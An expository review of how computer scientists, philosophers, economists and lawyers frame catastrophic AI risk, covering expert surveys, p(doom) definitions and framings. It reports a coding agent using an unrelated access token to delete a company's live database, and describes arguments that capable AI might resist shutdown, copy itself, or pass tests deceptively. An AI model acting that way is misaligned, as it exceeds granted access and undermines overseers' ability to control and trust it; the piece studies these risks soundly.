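# How academic disciplines frame catastrophic AI risk and why their conclusions differ

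## What is being compared when disciplines disagree about catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, possibly including human extinction. Computer scientists mostly ask whether developers can build very capable systems that do what people intend. Philosophers examine the arguments for expecting a disaster and ask what it would destroy. Economists weigh the possible losses against the growth that AI may bring, and lawyers ask who is legally responsible for harm and what a state may forbid. Management scholars, who have written least, study the organisations that build and use the systems. They all reach different conclusions about how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it. Some of these differences are real disagreements, and others come from using the same words for different things.

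Discussion of catastrophic AI risk began among philosophers and on internet forums. Before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he and Vincent Müller, then both at Oxford, wrote to the hundred most cited AI researchers to ask what they expected. In the letter, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they begged even those who thought the exercise "futile or misguided" to reply. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the worry into his own field's terms in 2014, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) set out a research agenda for it. Wider attention came in 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) brought the question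 to the *International Journal of Forecasting*, which economists read. Legislators in the European Union and California wrote rules for the most capable models, and legal scholars followed with work such as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). By autumn 2026 the argument had spread into politics and the daily news.

### How large, how lasting and by when

Authors disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and statutes set their own thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at harm to about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, with recovery still possible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the political and social order.

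An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the disagreement is over the second half of that definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys the rival definitions and concludes that extinction alone does not cover all the cases of interest. Suppose that AI systems take over every important decision and people live long, comfortable lives under them. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost its larger possibilities. Another forum post, *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, counters that it seems odd to call people doomed if they are otherwise flourishing.

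P(doom) is a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with better reasoning, and people use it to mean different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of them: the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two hundred years, or soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or beats people at most intellectual work. The last is a conditional probability. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century, and thinks it would prove fatal half the time, can truthfully give their p(doom) as either 50%, assuming AGI arrives, or 10%, without that assumption.

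*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study of eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters" with strong records at predicting world events. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Participants also estimated the chance, over the next thousand years, of a broader set of outcomes that also included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. For these, the median was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

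Two people who share all of the median sceptic's views could quote figures that differ by a factor of 250, one giving the 0.12% and the other the 30%, because these are answers to different questions. This does not explain the gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100, since both groups answered the same question.

Wording alone can also change the estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked some AI researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%, even though the second scenario is a special case of the first and so cannot be more probable.

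### Three routes to a catastrophe

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The system itself drives the harm, for instance by gaining control that nobody meant it to have. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, such as a terrorist who uses it to design a pathogen. In an accident, neither a person nor the AI system aims at the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

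Authors classify these routes differently. Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, set accidents aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as making every other risk worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside unreliability. All three also include a category for harms that no single person or system causes, including those that build up gradually.

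Reducing the risk from one route to catastrophe can also raise the risk from another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so when the user wants to cause terrible harm.

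### One deleted database, five framings

A framing is a choice about what kind of problem something is, and it determines which causes, evidence and remedies count. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that even neutral-looking definitions of AI partly frame the problem. It cites a finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, a definition that may shift policy towards future threats.

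A minor event shows how framings work. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and run code with little supervision. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume turned out to hold live data, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the backups were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway later recovered the data.

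One can read this incident as a company giving a powerful tool access it should not have had. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an AI agent access to production code, and the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, lists PocketOS as the deployer. This reading reflects the tool framing, which treats AI as an instrument whose effects depend on the people and organisations that use it. The remedies are those for any dangerous equipment, such as narrower permissions, separate backups and closer supervision.

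Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote more like a customer whose suppliers had let him down. He said he had bought the best model the industry sold and configured it with explicit safety rules, and he had now contacted lawyers. Under the product framing, AI is a good whose maker is responsible for defects, so the advertising, the warnings and the availability of a safer design all become evidence. Makers can respond by removing features. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study based on interviews with 35 developers at IBM, found that they reduced the risks of agentic products by making them less agentic, which took away some of what made the products valuable.

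The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". That wording belongs to the agent framing, in which AI is a system that pursues its own goals across many situations. Under this framing, the important fact is that a program with a small task met an obstacle and went outside the task to remove it. An investigator would check whether the same model does this elsewhere and look for the remedy in its training, because better security for one database would not solve the problem.

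The adversary framing adds the assumption that the system may work against its makers and hide it. Nothing in the accounts of PocketOS points to this, but the assumption changes how one reads the evidence. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote, in part, "I violated every principle I was given". Someone who suspects an adversary gives that apology no weight, because a system with something to hide would apologise as well. Live Science also discounts it, but on the grounds that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. Shah and colleagues summarise the driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary" and borrow their second line of defence from computer security, which limits and monitors an untrusted insider's access. In practice this may mean the same narrow token that a careful user would have issued anyway, but the safeguard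 must now hold against a system that is trying to get round it.

Crane also blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, writing, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API." His view is close to the sociotechnical framing, which treats AI as one part of a system that also includes institutions, workers, users and power. This framing raises the questions of why one token gave so much access and why the backups were stored with the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway responded by extending its 48-hour delay on deletions, a change to the system around the model rather than to the model itself. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of workplace agents, builds on the principle that testing the technology alone cannot establish safety.

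Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, takes the idea furthest, using an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. In the debate over whether guns or people kill, Latour argued that a person with a gun differs from the same person without one, so neither acts alone. Singhal argues that a trained model likewise carries the judgments of the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs and wrote its principles, so it is neither a neutral tool nor an independent agent. On this view, saying that a model "went rogue" blames a machine for a gap in human judgment. A defender of the agent framing could accept this account of the model's origins and still want to know what it will do next, especially since Singhal grants that training sometimes produces behaviour none of the contributors anticipated.

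### What a discipline is

A discipline here means a group of scholars who share training, journals, standards of evidence and rewards, all of which affect what they write. A philosopher can build a career on careful arguments about systems that do not yet exist, while a machine-learning researcher usually needs an experiment or a proof. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites interviews with about a hundred AI experts which suggest that machine-learning researchers prefer texts by their own colleagues, with more technical detail and less philosophy. An argument can therefore fail to gain acceptance in another discipline for reasons unrelated to its quality.

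Experts within a discipline also disagree. Field contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In Field's own survey of 111 AI experts, beliefs clustered around "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", so two of the framings above divide a single discipline. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the sizes of the two groups are uncertain. Many authors also work across disciplines. Singhal belongs to a school of computer science and argues from French sociology, and Bostrom and Müller are philosophers who ran an opinion survey.

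### Facts, values and questions

Some disagreements are about facts. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried and sceptical groups both put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Evidence could in principle settle this, but slowly. One of the best tests the participants found was whether evaluators would detect dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous replication, by 2030, and it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence, as the worried participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

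Disagreements about values concern how bad an outcome would be and what people should give up to avoid it. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of the sceptics wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. People who give very different probabilities may therefore want the same policy. Others may agree on the probability but disagree about how much economic growth to sacrifice, or how much future generations matter.

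Other disagreements are about which question to ask. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who says that people who make a decision take a risk, while those affected by it face a danger. In these terms, a company that releases a powerful model takes a risk and puts the public in danger. Someone who calculates how much risk the company should accept and someone who asks what entitles it to endanger others are answering different questions. Singhal similarly distinguishes security, where a model stays within limits its owner wrote, from safety, where the remaining risk is one that society tolerates. Two people could accept every test result for a model, and one could report that it passed while the other replied that nobody had shown it to be safe.

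In practice, these kinds of disagreement are mixed together. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". A person might reject it because they expect AGI soon, or because they expect it late but think that a distant catastrophe deserves work now. The percentage does not separate these two reasons.

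## Do estimates of the danger differ by discipline?

Experts disagree widely in surveys about how dangerous advanced AI is, and most of the disagreement seems to be within disciplines rather than between them. Economists and AI specialists expect similar progress in AI and disagree moderately about its economic effects. The gaps are larger between AI safety researchers and other computer scientists, and between AI risk specialists and people with strong general forecasting records. The surveys include few philosophers, lawyers or management scholars, so how much these groups differ is mostly unknown.

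### Early polls of computer scientists and philosophers

Computer scientists already disagreed about the danger in 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

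In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran one of the few polls to ask people from both philosophy and computer science about catastrophe. They asked respondents to assume that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

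| Group | Answers (response rate) | Median year by which such a machine is 50% likely | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| Hundred most cited AI researchers | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

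All four groups expected human-level AI at around the same time, but the two conference groups rated catastrophe two to four times as likely as the other two did. Müller and Bostrom call these the "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The labels fit badly, since most people at the AGI conferences did technical work. They had also chosen to attend meetings about human-level AI and its risks, and that interest may explain their answers better than their training does.

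The philosophy conference's estimates are harder to explain this way, because many participants were critical of grand claims about AI progress. They and the Greek researchers gave similar chances, 60% and 55%, that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of matching them, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of three. This is weak evidence that the disciplines really do disagree about the consequences, since it comes from 43 people at one conference and 26 from a mailing list of about 250.

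A much larger survey of AI researchers followed in 2023, in which a change of wording moved the median from 5% to 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the version with the 5% median, and that their mean estimate was 16.2%. So at least half of them gave 5% or less, while a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to more than three times the median.

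The same split exists among the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. LeCun puts the probability of doom close to zero, while Grey and Segerie list Hinton's estimate as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%.

### Where computer scientists part ways

Field's 2025 survey suggests that safety researchers differ from others in machine learning more in doubting that people could stop an advanced AI than in expecting it to resist. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers, academics and people in industry gave similar answers on whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced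 AI (averages of 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36). They differed greatly on the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (1.29, 2.93 and 2.71).

The safety researchers' averages come from very few people, probably seven. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which would be about ten people out of 111. But the percentages for the occupational groups give whole numbers of people only if the total is 86, which would mean eight safety researchers, and Field notes that 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The gap on the off switch is too wide to dismiss as noise, but people become safety researchers partly because they already doubt that AI will be easy to control.

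Answers also differed by whether respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average score of 3.4, while those who never wanted it built gave it 1.8. This gap is much wider than the one between academics and industry. People may oppose AGI because they think it uncontrollable, or they may find the technical worries more convincing because they already oppose it. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

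Field's two clusters of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", come from correlations between statements. Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the trade-off between AI risk and economic growth, describes the clusters as two polarised camps. This overstates the evidence, because Field grouped statements rather than people and counted correlations as low as 0.25. Many respondents held views from both sides. Because 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

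Field suggests that sceptics may not know the safety literature. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. But in the survey's results, 21% is the share who said they knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true share is probably higher.

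Even with the figure corrected, familiarity and concern are correlated. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people also have more reason to read the literature. Field had respondents read a short passage, in some cases an argument for taking AI risk seriously, and found no clear effect on their opinions. Five minutes of reading can't show much about what years of familiarity might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only lack information.

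AI researchers give a very different impression when they answer an open question. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them, in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, who categorised most of the answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

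Karanam reads this as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It is good evidence of what concerns researchers, but weak evidence of how probable they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The figure for extinction also depends on the coding, since "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, the three would total 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation.

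### Economists and AI specialists

Economics is the only other discipline here whose members anyone has surveyed in detail. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared 69 economists with 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents, who took about eight hours on average, read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave each a probability. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast the US economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn.

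The table combines results from the paper and from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the non-profit that ran the study. The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians.

| Group | Probability of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Annual GDP growth around 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
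| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI specialists agree closely on how fast AI will advance but disagree about the effects of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, AI specialists expect economic growth 1.5 times as high as economists do, and unemployment of 8% in 2050 compared with the economists' 6%. To explain their forecasts, the economists mostly cited the slow spread of earlier technologies. The two groups' forecasts still overlap heavily. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's range for growth around 2050 was 1.0% to 7.0%, and the typical AI specialist's was 2.3% to 9.3%.

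Karger and colleagues also measured how much economists disagree, and about what, by dividing the total variance in their forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 into three parts. Each economist's own uncertainty made up about 84% of the variance. Disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI progress would bring made up 16%, and disagreement about which level of progress to expect made up 0.3%. The economists did disagree about the pace of AI, since a quarter of them gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance or less and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But Karger and colleagues conclude, against an earlier analysis by Cunningham (2025), that this is not the main reason the economic forecasts differ. The scenarios were broad, though, so two people who both chose "rapid" may have imagined different AI systems, and some of the 16% could be disagreement about AI.

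A second project by the same institute had a similar result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* introduces a panel that answers monthly questions about AI. According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the differences among its economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts are statistically small. In February 2026 the panel's members gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were nearly the same.

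None of this shows that economists and AI specialists agree about catastrophe, because Karger and colleagues did not ask how likely one was. In their written explanations, some economists listed existential risk and social collapse among the things that might reduce GDP. Such worries barely affect a median forecast, because an economist who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI wipes out the economy would give almost the same median for growth as one who thinks there is no chance.

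The economists' and the public's forecasts for growth and employment differed only modestly, but 13.7% of the economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public.

### Specialists in AI risk and general forecasters

The highest estimates come from people who work on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 such specialists from 37 countries, who answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, they estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030. If companies and governments carried on as they were, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for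 weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five kinds stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures are less alarming than they look beside AI researchers' 5% median for extinction or permanent disempowerment, which had no deadline, because they cover a much wider range of outcomes. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Very few such events would come close to ending humanity. A researcher could, without contradiction, put extinction at 5%, tell the London team that misinformation worries them most, and give false information a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the Delphi panel's average.

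The choice of participants probably also raised the figures. The specialists rated only the risks they knew about, and people tend to study the risks that worry them. Some of the specialists had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and also that their panel had no track record in forecasting. Their main results pool the answers of everyone from AI researchers to policy advisers, so they cannot show whether the disciplines on the panel disagreed.

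Superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting records, give much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They note that in long-range forecasting, domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In such tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

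In a 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would narrow the gap between worried and sceptical groups. After eight weeks of debate, the two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 still differed by more than a factor of 100.

People new to the topic are easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard about his book on the subject. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered the same survey before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had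 heard only a little about the topic raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have reported higher numbers because they felt social pressure after the talk. Either way, a survey's results may partly depend on whether its respondents have recently heard a persuasive talk.

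### Who answers, and what nobody has asked

Estimates also depend heavily on who takes part, as the Harvard audience shows. Its median was about 50% before anyone spoke, ten times the median among AI researchers on a similar question, and its members had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. More careful surveys have a milder version of the same problem. Field's response rate was low, and only about 20% of the people Saeri and colleagues invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and offered them $100 an hour, but only 147 (3%) finished.

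Worried people may be keener to answer a survey about AI risk, which would make its results exaggerate the concern. This is less plausible for a survey about economic growth. Selection can also work the other way. Kestin and Soares point out that people who think AI is likely to end in disaster may avoid a career in building it, which would lower the average among AI researchers. Karger and colleagues adjusted their economists' answers for experience and region, because participants were younger and more often European than those invited. Nobody can make the same adjustment for opinions about AI, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who declined.

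No one seems to have asked computer scientists, philosophers, economists, lawyers and management scholars the same question about extinction in a survey. A recent round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes closest. AI experts, superforecasters and the public estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The panel has groups for computer scientists, economists, industry and policy, but none for philosophers, lawyers or management scholars.

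Without such a survey, people tend to treat individuals as representative of their fields. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six in a 2020 book, with AI contributing some 10 percentage points. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the average in March 2026 was 5%, with about 3 points from AI. Ord is a single philosopher who chose to write a book about existential risk, so this gap does not establish a general difference between philosophers and forecasters. The same paper breaks the probability of an AI catastrophe into four steps and uses illustrative values for each, because its authors knew of no survey that had asked experts for them. Even if economists and philosophers gave the same total probability, they might disagree about every step.

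### Whose forecasts have been right so far

Another way to judge the groups is by their forecasting record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

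Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, although he rates his own forecasts as too slow as well. Some other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters have sometimes been accurate, but when they missed badly, they usually underestimated progress.

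This record should lower confidence in superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. It also weakens the argument, accepted by many of Field's respondents, that AGI is too far away to worry about. It is much less useful for judging who is right about catastrophe, because both sides of the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still disagreed about the danger. Forecasters can also be wrong about what AI can do but right about its effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

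It will also take a long time to test the estimates against events. Suppose the worried group's 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2023. The risk would be about 0.3% a year, and the chance of a given decade passing without a catastrophe would be about 97%. On the sceptics' figure of 0.12%, that chance would be over 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore fit both estimates and do little to show which is right. If the danger comes mostly after AI surpasses people, as many of the worried expect, the years before that point would be even weaker evidence.

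## Why do some computer scientists treat advanced AI as a possible adversary, and others as ordinary technology?

Some computer scientists plan for advanced AI as they would for a hostile intruder. Others expect it to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform society and stayed under human direction. AI ethics researchers see the main danger in the companies and institutions that build and use the systems. Much of the disagreement is about what a developer would have to show before calling a system safe, and at what stage between development and widespread use people could still stop a disaster.

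### Optimisers and attackers

The adversary framing draws on machine learning and computer security. In machine learning, developers choose an objective, which is a numerical score, and a training procedure adjusts billions of the system's internal values to raise it. The developers do not write out the resulting behaviour themselves. The objective is nearly always a stand-in for what they want. For example, they may want true and useful answers but train the model on human raters' approval. For a weak model the difference hardly matters, because the easiest way to please a rater is to give a good answer. A stronger model can also find answers that are wrong but persuasive, and training rewards those just as much.

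In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues extended this worry to systems that plan and act on their own. A system with almost any long-term goal will achieve less of it if people switch the system off, so a capable planner has a reason to prevent that. They suggest such a system might win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself across the world's servers as computer worms do. It could do this without malice, but it would need goals that it pursues across many situations, and people who see AI as a controllable tool doubt that it would have them.

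A developer cannot tell what a model's goals are from its good behaviour in training alone, because different values can produce the same behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models can go through identical training in good behaviour and come out with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand.

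Computer security adds the habit of planning for the worst case. Unlike a storm hitting a bridge, an attacker looks for weak points, so security engineers judge a system by its weakest point and assume that someone will find it. A powerful optimiser also finds weak points. If a system can score higher by exploiting a supervisor's blind spot, training will tend to discover how, whether or not the system has intentions, and the effect on the supervisor is much the same as an attack.

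### Dangerous until shown safe

Treating advanced AI as a possible adversary reverses the usual burden of proof, as Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and strong average results are enough. A safety researcher has to show that a system will not do something, even when a user tries to provoke it or when conditions differ from those of the test. Average results are weak evidence of this, because a system that behaves well in 99.9% of cases may do something terrible in the rest. If the harm could be irreversible, researchers also cannot let the system fail a few times and learn from it, as engineers often do.

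The possibility of deception weakens the evidence further. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and gives it a test that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well, it would always pass too, and the estimate should stay at 10% however often the test is repeated. The evaluator needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as evidence that it lacks the ability to do the harm or to hide what it is doing.

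Someone who reasons this way treats a capable system as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues asked governments to adopt that rule, which would require companies to show that the risks of their plans were acceptably small.

The standard is very hard to meet. US aviation guidance sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of that rate from test flights alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, so they also rely on backup systems and detailed knowledge of how aircraft fail. Navaie uses the figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics or settled list of failure modes. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe.

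A sceptic may fairly ask what evidence would ever be enough. Navaie answers that it should be stronger where the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse, and that outsiders should be able to check it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. A sample this small, coded by one person, cannot give a precise rate, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon in AI safety research.

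A recent exchange between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows the reversed burden of proof in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misalignment in eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading for security specialists, the company had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

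In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

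Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the present level of risk but disagree about how much to trust the argument for it. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, that reason weakens as models become more capable, whereas good values or strong safeguards might last. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its report, noting that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that these could change suddenly as models grow. Developers now plan some safeguards on the assumption that a future model might try to deceive them.

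### Experiments on model misbehaviour

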